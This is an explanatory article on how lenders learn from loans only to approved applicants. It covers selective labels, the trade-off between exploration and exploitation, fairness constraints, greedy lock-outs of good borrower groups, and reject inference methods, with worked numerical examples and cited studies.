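# Fairness constraints on exploration and exploitation in lending, and what lenders learn about rejected applicants

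## Why does a lender not know whether rejected applicants would have repaid?

Credit scoring means estimating how likely a loan applicant is to repay, using what the lender knows about that person. Lenders usually do this with a statistical model fitted to their past loans. Those records show repayment only for the applicants the lender chose to approve, so it doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A lender can learn some of what is missing by approving some applicants its model would reject and seeing whether they repay. These experimental loans lose money when they fail, and the lender has to choose who receives them, so fairness between groups of applicants, such as men and women, matters both in the model and in the choice of who gets these loans. Published results are mixed on whether fairness rules help a lender learn faster.

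Suppose a nurse with a credit score of 700 and a cook with a score of 640 apply to the same lender for the same loan, and the lender approves nobody below 660. The nurse gets the loan, and two years later the lender can record whether the nurse repaid or defaulted. The cook is rejected and may borrow elsewhere or go without. Either way, the lender never learns whether the cook would have repaid this loan.

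A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and it may reject most of them. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 became loans with a known outcome and 337,277 were rejected, so the company learned the outcome of about one application in seven. It made no loans that year to anyone with a credit score below 660, so there are no repayment outcomes for that group, which accounted for 46% of applications.

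### Selective labels and partial feedback

In machine learning, a *label* is the outcome that a model learns to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". Ordinary supervised learning assumes that every training case has a label. For example, a model that sorts photographs of animals trains on photographs that are each labeled with the animal's name, regardless of what an earlier model guessed. In lending, the labels are *selective* because they exist only for applicants who received loans. Such data come from *partial feedback* (also called one-sided or censored feedback), in which the decision-maker sees the outcome after only one of two possible decisions.

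Lenders lack repayment records for the applicants they thought worst, not for a random sample, so they can't safely fit a model to the other applicants and apply it to everyone. More data of the same kind will not reveal how the rejected applicants would have done. In the LendingClub data, 8,644 of the 53,367 loans defaulted. The share of all applicants who would have repaid could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 98%, if every one would have repaid. Neither extreme is believable, but to rule them out a lender needs either new evidence about the rejected applicants or an assumption about them, which the statistical methods known as reject inference supply.

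*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes problems where every case has a label but some are hidden from problems where a label comes into being only after a positive decision. Some medical data are of the first kind. A hospital may lose track of a patient who goes elsewhere for care, but as Mansouri notes, it can sometimes recover the outcome later by linking records. Lending looks more like the second kind. Whether an applicant repays depends on the instalments and on what the applicant does with the money, and without a loan there are no instalments. A lender can look for clues about what a rejected applicant would have done, but there is no repayment outcome to recover.

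A version of this problem arises in medicine, where doctors often confirm a disease only in the patients they select for a definitive test. Estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy that rest on those patients can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Computer scientists had an early name for the problem, "apple tasting", because one finds out about an apple only by tasting it. The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues about bail. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for the hearing only if the judge releases that person. The paper's method for testing whether a predictive model would do better than the judges relies on differences between decision makers. Such differences are scarce in lending with a fixed cutoff.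 If nobody lends below 660, there is no lenient loan officer whose approvals could show whether applicants below that score would repay.

The bail research carried over easily to credit, because approving a loan plays the same role in the problem as releasing a defendant. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, shifted the question from evaluating decisions to learning how to make them. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, cite the bail research as a precedent and use a bank as their running example. Research on credit had also identified the problem independently. Achab, Clémençon and Garivier (2018), in *Profitable Bandits*, observed that lenders build new scoring rules from data on clients selected by an earlier rule, then apply the new rules to people the earlier one would have excluded.

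### Lending as a choice between two actions

A *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is a repeated choice between actions whose payoffs the chooser can learn only by trying them. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) models lending this way. When an applicant arrives, the lender sees some facts about that person, such as income and credit history, and approves or rejects the loan. If the lender approves, it learns whether it gained or lost money, but if it rejects, its payoff is zero and it learns nothing. The model assumes that the outcome of an approved loan arrives at once, whereas a real loan takes months or years to be repaid or default.

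Pacchiano and colleagues set the gain and the loss both at 1. Keswani and colleagues, in their simulations, use a gain of 200 on a repaid loan and a loss of 500 on a default, because a default usually costs a lender more than a repaid loan earns. These are round numbers for an experiment and do not come from any bank's accounts. They are enough to work out when a loan is worth making. If *p* is the probability that the applicant repays, the expected payoff of approving is

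200*p* − 500(1 − *p*) = 700*p* − 500.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than 500/700, or about 71%. In general, the break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so it is one half when the gain and loss are equal. Achab and colleagues derive the same rule for a bank that gets back either the full loan plus interest at rate *r* or nothing. The bank should lend when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). The payoffs of 200 and 500 match a loan of 500 at 40% interest over its whole life, with nothing recovered after a default. At 10% interest, the break-even probability rises to 91%.

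The rule therefore rejects some applicants who are more likely to repay than to default. For example, it turns down applicants with a 70% chance of repaying. On average, seven out of ten of them would have repaid, but the lender will not find out which ones.

All this assumes that *p* is known, but a lender has only an estimate. *Exploitation* means approving applicants if the current model's best estimate of *p* is above 5/7 and rejecting them otherwise. *Exploration* means approving some applicants whom that rule would reject, or about whom the lender has little information, to learn whether they repay.

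An invented example shows why exploration can be profitable. A lender starts to receive applications from self-employed people with short credit histories. It thinks it equally likely that 90% of them would repay and that only 50% would, so its best estimate is 70%. At that rate each loan has an expected payoff of −10, and a lender that only exploits would reject them all. But if the true rate is 90%, each loan earns 130 on average, and if it is 50%, each loses 150. Thirty exploratory loans would cost 300 in expectation and would almost certainly show which rate is correct, since about 27 borrowers would repay in the good case and about 15 in the bad one. If another thousand such people apply later, there is an even chance that the lender could earn about 130,000 by lending to them, which it would have missed by rejecting everyone.

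*Regret* is the total expected payoff a lender loses by having to learn the best rule instead of knowing it from the start. For each applicant, the loss is the larger of zero and 700*p* − 500, minus the expected payoff of the lender's actual decision. Regret is the sum of these losses. In the example, if the self-employed repay 90% of the time, every rejection adds 130 to regret, and a thousand rejections add 130,000. If they repay half the time, the thirty exploratory loans add 4,500 before the lender stops making them. Losses on exploratory loans appear in the lender's accounts, but profit missed through wrong rejections does not, so a lender that only exploits has no way to notice it.

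### Measuring errors and fairness

Several common ways to judge a lender's decisions depend on outcomes the lender does not observe. Suppose there are ten applicants in two groups of five, and an outside observer could know whether the rejected ones would have repaid.

| | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Rejected, would have repaid | Rejected, would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
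| Group A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The lender can fill in the two columns for approved applicants. For the rejected applicants, it knows only that there was one in group A and three in group B.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B | Needs the outcomes of rejected applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of all applicants whom the lender approves | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% | No |
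| False discovery rate (FDR) | Share of approved applicants who default | 1/4 = 25% | 0/2 = 0% | No |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% | Yes |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants who would default that the lender approves | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0% | Yes |

With the payoffs above, a lender earns an average of 200 − 700 × FDR per approved loan. It breaks even when 2/7 of these loans (about 29%) default. At an FDR of 15%, it earns an average of 95 per loan.

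Two measures of fairness between groups come from the same table. The *statistical rate disparity* is the difference between the groups' approval rates, here 40 percentage points. It takes no account of who would repay. *Equal opportunity*, a standard that Valdrighi and colleagues credit to Hardt and co-authors (2016), requires equal true positive rates: people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Here the gap is 25 points. (Usage varies. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, apply the same name to equal false positive rates.)

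A lender can compute the approval gap from its own files, but computing the equal-opportunity gap from them gives a meaningless answer. Among approved applicants, all three good borrowers in group A and both in group B got a loan, so the rate is 100% in each group and the gap is zero. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap is always zero when a lender measures it on its own loan book, however it treats applicants, because everyone in that sample was approved.

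The "No" beside the FDR holds only for decisions already made. Suppose the lender in the opening example is considering lowering its cutoff from 660 to 640. It can work out the new approval rates from the applications alone, but the new FDR depends on whether people who never had a loan would have repaid. Anyone testing a new model on old data faces the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit-lending algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

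A *fairness constraint* turns one of these measures into a condition on the model. To train a classifier, a program searches many possible decision rules for the one that does best on the training data, for instance the one that earns the most. With a constraint, it picks the best rule among those that keep the gap between groups within a set tolerance, such as approval rates no more than five percentage points apart. A rule can meet this condition and still make bad decisions. Bechavod and colleagues give the example of a lender that tosses a coin to choose between approving all women and no men, and approving all men and no women. Its error rates are exactly equal across the two groups, even though it uses nothing in the applications except gender.

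A lender can usually satisfy a fairness constraint in more than one way. The lender in the table could equalise approval rates by approving two more people in group B or by rejecting two more in group A. Both options are equally fair by this measure, but under partial feedback the lender would see two more repayment outcomes with the first option and two fewer with the second. The choice therefore also affects the data it has for training its next model.

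Fairness constraints also complicate how regret is measured. Pacchiano and colleagues compare the lender with the best rule overall. Bechavod and colleagues count wrong decisions instead of money, and compare the lender with the best rule that meets the fairness constraint. Their measure of regret therefore excludes any accuracy lost by meeting the constraint, so it can be low even when that loss is large.

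## How does learning only from approved loans distort a credit model?

A lender can discover that it has wrongly approved a type of applicant because some of these borrowers default, and the next model, trained on those defaults, rates similar applicants lower. If it wrongly rejects a type of applicant, it gets no repayment data on them and so has nothing with which to correct the next model. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (Gal, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls such false rejections self-reinforcing.

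*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a very small example in which every model in a certain range approves only one type of applicant, and every applicant of that type has a good outcome. However long the lender operates, its records contain only successes from that type and nothing about anyone else.

### How bad luck shuts out good borrowers

Suppose 85% of applicants in a score band would repay. At the payoffs used earlier, the break-even rate is 71.4% and each loan in the band earns 95 on average, so the lender should approve everyone in it. But the lender doesn't know the true repayment rate. It estimates that rate from the share of its past loans in the band that were repaid, and it keeps lending only while that share is above 71.4%.

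Suppose it has made ten loans in the band. Eight repayments would keep the band open, and seven would close it. If *R* is the number repaid, the chance of seven or fewer is

P(*R* ≤ 7) = 1 − P(8) − P(9) − P(10) = 1 − 0.276 − 0.347 − 0.197 ≈ 0.18.

So there is an 18% chance that the lender stops lending to a profitable band. After that, its record permanently stays at seven repayments out of ten, and it loses 95,000 in profit for every thousand applicants it turns away. With 100 past loans, the lender would stop lending only if 71 or fewer were repaid, and the chance of that is about 0.03%.

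Now suppose that only 60% of the band would repay, so that each loan loses 80 on average. After ten loans, there is a 17% chance that eight or more borrowers have repaid and the band looks profitable. At this stage, the lender is about as likely to be too optimistic about a bad band as too pessimistic about the good one. But an optimistic lender keeps lending, and after a hundred loans the chance that the bad band still looks profitable is under 1%. A pessimistic lender stops lending, so it never collects the repayment data that would correct its mistake.

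The 0.03% figure applies to a band that already has 100 loans, perhaps because the lender used to be more generous. A new lender has to get through its first ten loans to reach a hundred. The 18% figure applies only if the lender waits for ten outcomes before it judges the band. If it applies its rule after every loan, a default on any of the first three closes the band, because the share repaid is then at most two thirds. The chance of a default among those three is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, and later closures bring the total risk of a lock-out to about half.

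This matters for fairness because some groups have less lending history than others. Suppose that 85% of applicants in the band would repay in both group A and group B, but the lender has made 100 loans to group A and only ten to group B. If it estimates the two groups separately, the chance of wrongly closing the band is 0.03% for group A and 18% for group B. Across twenty such bands, it would close three or four to group B on average, and almost certainly none to group A. This can happen even if the lender doesn't record group membership. If group B's members mostly have short credit histories, a model that uses the length of the history will still separate the groups.

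The lender could avoid most of these lock-outs by pooling all 110 loans into one estimate. That works here because the two groups repay equally well. If their repayment rates differed, the estimate for group B would mostly reflect how group A's borrowers repay.

### Greedy learners that never recover

Most credit models use one equation for all applicants, so they pool information across them. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) shows that such a model can still get stuck making the same errors. The paper studies a *greedy* learner, which only exploits. The learner refits its equation to the cases it has approved, then approves everyone whose predicted outcome is above a cutoff.

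In the theorem, one type of applicant makes up a tenth of the population and shares no features with the rest (formally, its feature vector is orthogonal to all the others), so loans to other people carry no information about this type. The learner starts with a random sample of known outcomes, of which *n′* come from this type. Each outcome is the true average plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, so the learner's estimate of the type's average has a standard error of 1/√*n′*. If the true average is within one standard error above the cutoff, the estimate has at least a one in ten chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the learner rejects the type forever, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

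The theorem covers only types whose repayment rate is slightly above break-even relative to the standard error of the lender's estimate. A long history makes the standard error small, so in the cases the theorem covers, the profit lost on each rejected applicant must then be small too. The score band above is a slightly easier case for the lender. Its true repayment rate is 13.6 percentage points above break-even, while the standard error is about 11 points after ten loans and 3.6 points after a hundred. A lender with ten loans still wrongly rejects the band 18% of the time.

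Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations on ten public datasets in which every outcome is known. They trained an initial model on 5% of the cases, presented the rest in sequence, and hid the outcome of every case the learner rejected. They set the cutoff so that either 50% or 70% of cases fell below it. They measured the loss from each wrong decision as the distance between the cutoff and the case's expected outcome, which they estimated with a model fitted to the whole dataset. They compared the greedy learner with an adaptive one that also approves cases with uncertain predictions, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

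| Dataset | Share below cutoff | Model | Greedy loss | Adaptive loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 50% | Linear | 14.70 | 9.63 | 34% |
| German Credit | 50% | Logistic | 35.71 | 20.33 | 43% |
| German Credit | 70% | Logistic | 42.55 | 37.12 | 13% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 70% | Logistic | 17.47 | 17.43 | under 1% |
| Bank Marketing | 50% | Linear | 164.23 | 74.64 | 55% |
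| Bank Marketing | 50% | Logistic | 23.22 | 23.23 | none |

German Credit has 1,000 cases, so the first model had only about 50 to learn from. Bank Marketing is about customers who take up a bank product, not loans. Its gain is either the largest in the table or zero, depending on the type of model, so the harm from greedy learning is hard to predict from the dataset alone. The comparison also slightly favours the adaptive learner, because the researchers tuned it for each dataset and the greedy learner has nothing to tune.

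Gal and colleagues measured how many good cases the greedy classifier missed on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% of cases were positive. The greedy classifier approved 18% of cases and had a true positive rate of 59%. They also trained a classifier on a version of the data that hides the differences between accepted cases and the whole pool. Its true positive rate was 83%, but it approved 66% of cases and was wrong about more than two thirds of those. A lender that became more optimistic in this way would find more good borrowers but lose a lot of money on the bad ones.

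### Seeing only the top of the score range

A lock-out requires some bad luck in a small sample. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) describes a distortion that persists no matter how many loans the lender makes.

In their model, each applicant has a single score. The lender wants to know how scores are distributed among people who would repay and among people who would default, because the best cutoff depends on where these two distributions lie. It already knows their shapes and needs to estimate one number for each, such as the average score. Call the true number *ω* and the lender's estimate at time *t* *ω̂ₜ*. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

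- If the lender only exploits, the estimates end up too high: the limit of E[*ω̂ₜ*] as *t* grows is greater than *ω*, for both distributions.
- If the lender also approves applicants below the cutoff at random, *ω̂ₜ* converges to *ω* with probability 1.

Truncation causes the distortion. A lender that approves only applicants who score above a cutoff sees only the upper part of each distribution, which has a higher average than the whole.

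Suppose that people who would repay have an average score of 700 and people who would default have an average of 600. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 50, the two groups are equally large, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The best cutoff is then 650, halfway between the averages, and the lender approves 84% of the people who would repay. Among approved applicants, those who repay average 714 and those who default average 676. If the lender mistakes these for the averages of all applicants, it will move its cutoff to their midpoint, 695, and approve only 54% of the people who would repay. Its new data will then come only from applicants with even higher scores, which will raise its estimates again, though more slowly if it includes older data in the averages. The score also seems less useful than it is, because the gap between the two averages has shrunk from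 100 points to 38.

The proof of the first part follows the same logic. If the lender's estimate of the defaulters' average score is already too high, the cutoff is at least as high as the estimate, so every new defaulter it sees has a score above the estimate and can't pull it down. If the estimate starts too low, the new defaulters' scores still average more than the true figure. As they accumulate, they outweigh the old data, and the estimate rises past the true average and stays there. For the second part, the lender keeps all the outcomes it got by exploring below the cutoff and a matching fraction of those above it. This makes the sample representative of all applicants, so the estimate converges to the true average by the law of large numbers. Random exploration can be expensive because it includes people with very low scores, so bounded exploration, the method Yang and colleagues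 propose, sets a minimum score for exploration.

Their simulations agree with the theorem. Both estimates started too high, at 11 instead of 10 for people who would repay and at 8 instead of 7 for people who would default. Exploitation alone left both estimates too high, while exploration brought them down to the true values. Small groups remained a problem even with exploration. The Adult dataset has only 1,080 high earners who are not white, and the estimate for them had not reached the true value when the data ran out.

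The lender in the example could correct for the truncation by calculation, because it uses one score whose distribution has a known shape and only one unknown number. A normal distribution with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50 gives an average of 676 among defaulters above 650. Theorem 1 therefore describes a lender that treats its approved sample as representative. A more careful lender could correct the estimate without making any exploratory loans, but only if it were right about the shape of the part of the distribution it never sees.

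Many credit models estimate the probability of repayment for a given set of features, rather than score distributions. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, note that such a model, for example logistic regression, needs no correction if past approvals depended only on features it includes. Truncation alone does not bias it in the way Theorem 1 describes. Its predictions can still be wrong if the lender applies it far below the old cutoff, or if loan officers rejected applicants for reasons not recorded in their files.

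### How large is the distortion in real credit data?

Measuring the distortion requires outcomes for people whom a lender would normally reject. Kozodoi and colleagues had these outcomes from Monedo, an online lender that had approved a random sample of microloan applicants. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants.

The study first tested how well a lender can judge its own model. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the random sample, a model trained on accepted applicants had an AUC of about 0.80. Estimates that used only accepted applicants were off by about 0.12, a large error on a scale that effectively runs from 0.5 to 1. Their estimates of the false discovery rate were off by about 3.6 percentage points, when the true rate was about 24%. At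 the payoffs used above, a lender that planned for 20% defaults and got 24% would earn 32 per loan instead of 60.

The errors were larger in simulations, where the researchers could also train a model on all applicants. The false discovery rate was 1.4% when measured on accepted applicants but 21% among new applicants. The effect on the model itself was smaller, as training only on accepted applicants raised the false discovery rate by about 6 percentage points on average compared with training on all applicants. The model improved as loans accumulated, but it did not catch up with the one trained on everyone. These figures come from a high-risk simulated population in which only 30% of applicants were good risks. The harm shrank as the acceptance rate rose.

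In Theorem 1, Yang and colleagues' lender becomes too strict, but in the simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the model trained on accepted applicants was too optimistic about new ones because its training data included few bad risks. Selective data can therefore make a lender reject good applicants or approve bad ones, depending on how it builds its model. If it approves bad ones, further lending will expose the mistake.

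The records of accepted and rejected applicants also differ in ways other than missing outcomes. In the LendingClub files, Mansouri points out, the company's credit department may have reduced the amount shown on an issued loan, while the amount on a rejected application is what the person asked for. Rejected applicants described the purpose of the loan in their own words, while issued loans have a fixed category. These differences make it harder to apply a model trained on one file to the other.

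There is less evidence on whether the distortion differs between groups. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used American credit score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassifies many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate than the score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which they attributed to its better handling of low-quality data. This is consistent with the idea that lenders make more mistakes about people with thin records, but it doesn't show that past rejections caused the mistakes, since a record can be thin for other reasons.

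*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited 79,251 loans from 2019 on an American online lending platform and found that the platform's model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. The result for Black borrowers is the opposite of what one would expect if thin data always made models too pessimistic about minority groups. But the audit could compare predictions with repayments only for people who got loans, and their repayment data correct overly optimistic predictions over time. The audit can't show how many women or Black applicants the platform wrongly rejected. If the model also overestimated the risk of women just below the approval cutoff, the platform rejected some who would have repaid.

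### When a greedy lender recovers anyway

Under some conditions, a lender can learn what it needs without deliberately exploring. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove this in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* for a two-action bandit problem where each action's payoff is a weighted sum of the person's features plus noise. They extend the result to logistic models, which suit outcomes such as repayment and default.

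Their main condition is *covariate diversity*. Let *x* be the vector of a person's features. For every vector *u*, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

E[*x xᵀ* · 1(*xᵀu* ≥ 0)]

must be at least some positive constant *λ₀*. The indicator 1(*xᵀu* ≥ 0) keeps only the people on one side of a straight cut through the origin. The condition requires that, wherever one makes the cut, the people who remain still vary in every feature. The decision-maker's current beliefs amount to one such cut. So even if those beliefs are wrong, the people assigned to each action are varied enough to correct them. A second condition, the margin condition, limits how many people are close to the point where both actions pay the same. If both conditions hold, the regret of a greedy learner after *T* people grows only in proportion to log *T*, and no algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth. Without the margin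 condition the greedy learner still converges, but its regret may grow as fast as √*T*.

Lending tends to break the first condition. A credit model normally has an intercept, a constant that sets the overall level of repayment, and Bastani and colleagues note that an intercept violates covariate diversity. In lending, a model with a low enough intercept rejects everybody, so the lender gets no new data. The locked-out score band also fails the condition, because a lender's beliefs about the band can lead it to reject everyone there, and its other loans give it no information about the band. The same is true of the isolated type in Jiang and colleagues' theorem. The two results don't conflict, because they apply to different populations.

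Bastani and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that a greedy learner succeeds without covariate diversity, if it starts with some random samples of each action. The bound rises with the number of initial samples and with the gap between good and bad choices, and it falls as outcomes get noisier. When the greedy learner fails, its regret grows in proportion to the number of people. The score band shows the same pattern, since a hundred past loans almost guarantee success and ten leave at least an 18% chance of permanent failure.

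They cite two later studies that support greedy learning. Kannan and co-authors (2018) proved that it can achieve the best possible rate even if an adversary picks the people, as long as small random noise then perturbs their features. Bietti and co-authors (2018) tested it on 524 public datasets, and on more than 400 of them it had lower regret than a wide range of other bandit algorithms. These are strong results, but a learner in a standard bandit problem gets some information from every action, while a lender gets none from rejecting an applicant.

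Adding random noise to a learner's predictions can also help. Jiang and colleagues tested this on German Credit, using a linear model with half the cases below the cutoff, and the noise reduced the loss from 14.70 to 13.62. Noise that could only raise a prediction, and so only added approvals, reduced the loss to 11.12, which was still higher than the adaptive method's 9.63.

When loan officers make the decisions, some of this noise arises because one officer may approve an applicant whom another would reject. Automated lending removes this variation, so accidental exploration comes only from changes in the lender's applicants or its model. The platform in the 2025 audit approved and priced its loans with no human involvement, and Monedo's approvals were also fully automated.

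A lender can at least check whether its data are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that starts out greedy and runs such a check repeatedly. After *t* people, it computes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ*x xᵀ* for each action, and if any is below *λ₀t*/4, it switches to a method that explores on purpose. A lender could run a similar test on its approved loans. The test would detect a closed score band because the number of loans in that band would have stopped growing.

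## What can be inferred about rejected applicants without lending to them?

A lender that finds a closed score band in its records could make a few exploratory loans there. Those loans cost money, so lenders have long used *reject inference* instead. These statistical methods use the repayment outcomes of approved applicants and the application data of all applicants to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. They can help with rejected applicants who resemble approved ones. For a type of applicant the lender has never approved, the estimate depends on the lender's assumptions rather than its data.

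### What the lender has to assume

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, note that selective labels leave a model's average error *unidentified*, along with any fairness gap that depends on outcomes. Even an unlimited number of approved loans would be compatible with more than one answer. They add two assumptions to settle it:

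- *Selection on observables*: among applicants with the same recorded features *x*, those the lender approved and those it rejected are equally likely to repay.
- *Positivity*, or overlap: every applicant had some chance of approval, so P(approved | *x*) > 0 for every *x* that occurs.

Selection on observables fails when the decision used information that is missing from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt. If loan officers reject these people by hand and the judgment is not among the model's features, the rejected applicants are worse risks than approved ones who look the same in the data. The assumption can also fail when privacy rules stop a lender from using a feature that its earlier scorecard relied on. The lender can't test the assumption with its own loans, because the test requires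 outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

Satisfying one of the two assumptions tends to violate the other. A lender that automatically rejects everyone with a score below 660 decides only on recorded information, but gives those applicants no chance of approval. Loan officers who use their own judgment approve some people at every score, but often for reasons they don't write down.

### Extrapolating from approved applicants

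The simplest method fits a model to approved applicants and applies it to rejected ones. *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) lists this first among three classes of reject inference. The method is valid if both assumptions hold, because each rejected applicant then has approved counterparts who repay at the same rate as the rejected applicant would have.

Without positivity, the predicted repayment rate for rejected applicants depends on the type of model. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with a score below 660, and 90% of borrowers with a score of 700 repay, 85% of those at 680 and 80% of those at 660. A straight line through these points predicts 65% at a score of 600, which is below the break-even rate of 71.4%. A decision tree, which divides applicants into ranges and predicts the average of each, puts a score of 600 in its lowest range and predicts about 80%. Both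 models fit the existing loans, but the lender would reject an applicant with a score of 600 if it used the line and approve the same applicant if it used the tree.

Adding predicted outcomes for rejected applicants to the training data does not necessarily change the model. If a lender fits a logistic regression, predicts a repayment probability for each rejected applicant, and refits the same regression with those probabilities as outcomes, it gets the same equation back, because the new cases lie exactly on the old curve. The predictions can help if the model that makes them is more flexible than the final one. A simple final model can't fit every part of the data well, and including the rejected applicants makes it fit the whole pool better instead of only the approved part.

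Coston and colleagues tested this on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. They predicted outcomes with a flexible model (a random forest) and then fitted linear models to all applicants. These linear models ranked applicants better than every model trained only on funded loans. But they had no outcomes for unfunded applicants, so they simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults from recorded features. This guaranteed selection on observables, so the test can't show how well extrapolation works when that assumption fails.

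### Reweighting by the probability of approval

*Inverse-probability weighting* uses only observed loan outcomes and gives more weight to loans that were less likely to be approved. A loan to someone who had a one in ten chance of approval gets a weight of 10, because it represents ten applicants of that type.

| Score band | Applicants | Approved | Defaulted | Weight per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
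| Upper | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 2 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Lower | 1,000 | 0 | unknown | none |

In the raw loan book, 80 of 600 borrowers defaulted, or 13.3%. With the weights, the estimated default rate is

(50 × 2 + 30 × 10) / (500 × 2 + 100 × 10) = 400/2,000 = 20%.

This is a better estimate for the upper and middle bands together if selection on observables holds within each band. It leaves out the lower band, where there are no loans to weight and the weight would be 1/0, so the default rate across all three bands could be anywhere from 13.3% to 46.7%.

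Approval probabilities that are positive but very low also make estimates unreliable. If the lender had made only ten loans in the middle band, each would represent a hundred applicants, and one extra default would raise the band's estimated default rate by ten percentage points.

### Assigning labels to rejected applicants

Lenders can also give each rejected applicant an estimated outcome and train on it as if it were real. The crudest method is to label them all as defaults. *Hard cutoff augmentation* labels them by comparing the current model's prediction with a threshold. *Parceling* assigns defaults at random within each score range, at a rate the lender chooses. For example, if 20% of approved borrowers in a range defaulted, the lender might assume rejected applicants there are 1.5 times as likely to default, and label 30% of them as defaults.

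Each rule's accuracy depends on its assumption. Parceling can work even if loan officers used unrecorded information, but only if the lender guesses the multiplier correctly. In a range with no approvals, the lender has no observed rate to multiply.

Assigned labels can make a lock-out worse. In the score band described earlier, 85% of applicants would repay, but the lender stopped lending after only seven of its first ten borrowers did. If it then labels the next hundred rejected applicants as defaults, its data will show seven repayments among 110 people, and its mistaken decision to stop lending will look strongly supported even though it made only ten loans.

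A different approach, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, models approval and repayment together. It allows unrecorded factors to affect both, so it doesn't need selection on observables. Instead, it assumes a shape for the unexplained variation, usually a normal distribution. A lender that makes no loans below a fixed cutoff can't check that assumption for the applicants it rejects.

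### How much does reject inference improve a credit model?

Early studies asked whether these methods were worth using. Hand and Henley expressed this doubt in their title, as did Crook and Banasik. *Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?* (2004), by Crook and Banasik, tested reweighting and extrapolation, and found that reweighting helped less when a lender accepted more of its applicants. Most later studies could not settle the question because they tested their models on accepted applicants, which is misleading for the same reason that training on them is.

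Kozodoi and colleagues ran a better test, using data on microloans in Spain from Monedo, the online lender that had approved some applicants at random. The data covered 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 approved at random, with 2,409 features for each person. Among the accepted applicants, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% in the random sample. The researchers trained models with each method and tested them on the random sample. The default rates below are averages over policies that approve the best 20% to 40% of applicants.

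| Method | AUC | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made almost no difference, and labelling every rejected applicant as a default made the results much worse. At the payoffs used earlier, reweighting would earn about 3 more per loan than ignoring rejected applicants, and the researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, would earn about 12 more.

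In self-learning, a model labels new cases, trains on them and repeats. The best method in the comparison was a bias-aware version, which first discards the rejected applicants who differ most from the accepted ones, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who are most similar, because they add little. A logistic regression then labels only the applicants whose predicted risk is very high or very low, and adds more defaults than repayments to the training data. A stronger model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle stops when its estimated performance no longer improves. The initial discarding contributed most to the gain.

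In simulations, the method recovered about a quarter of the performance the lender lost by training only on accepted applicants. It helped when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, in a population where 30% were good risks. The Heckman model did better only when staff overrode more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions. It did very badly when approvals followed the scorecard closely, as they did at Monedo.

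The same study found a larger benefit in using rejected applicants to test a model. Its *Bayesian evaluation* takes each rejected applicant's default probability from an existing score, draws an outcome at random with that probability, and measures the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. It averages the results over many draws. On the Monedo data, this method cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and the error in the estimated default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the accepted applicants did not reduce the AUC error, which was 0.128.

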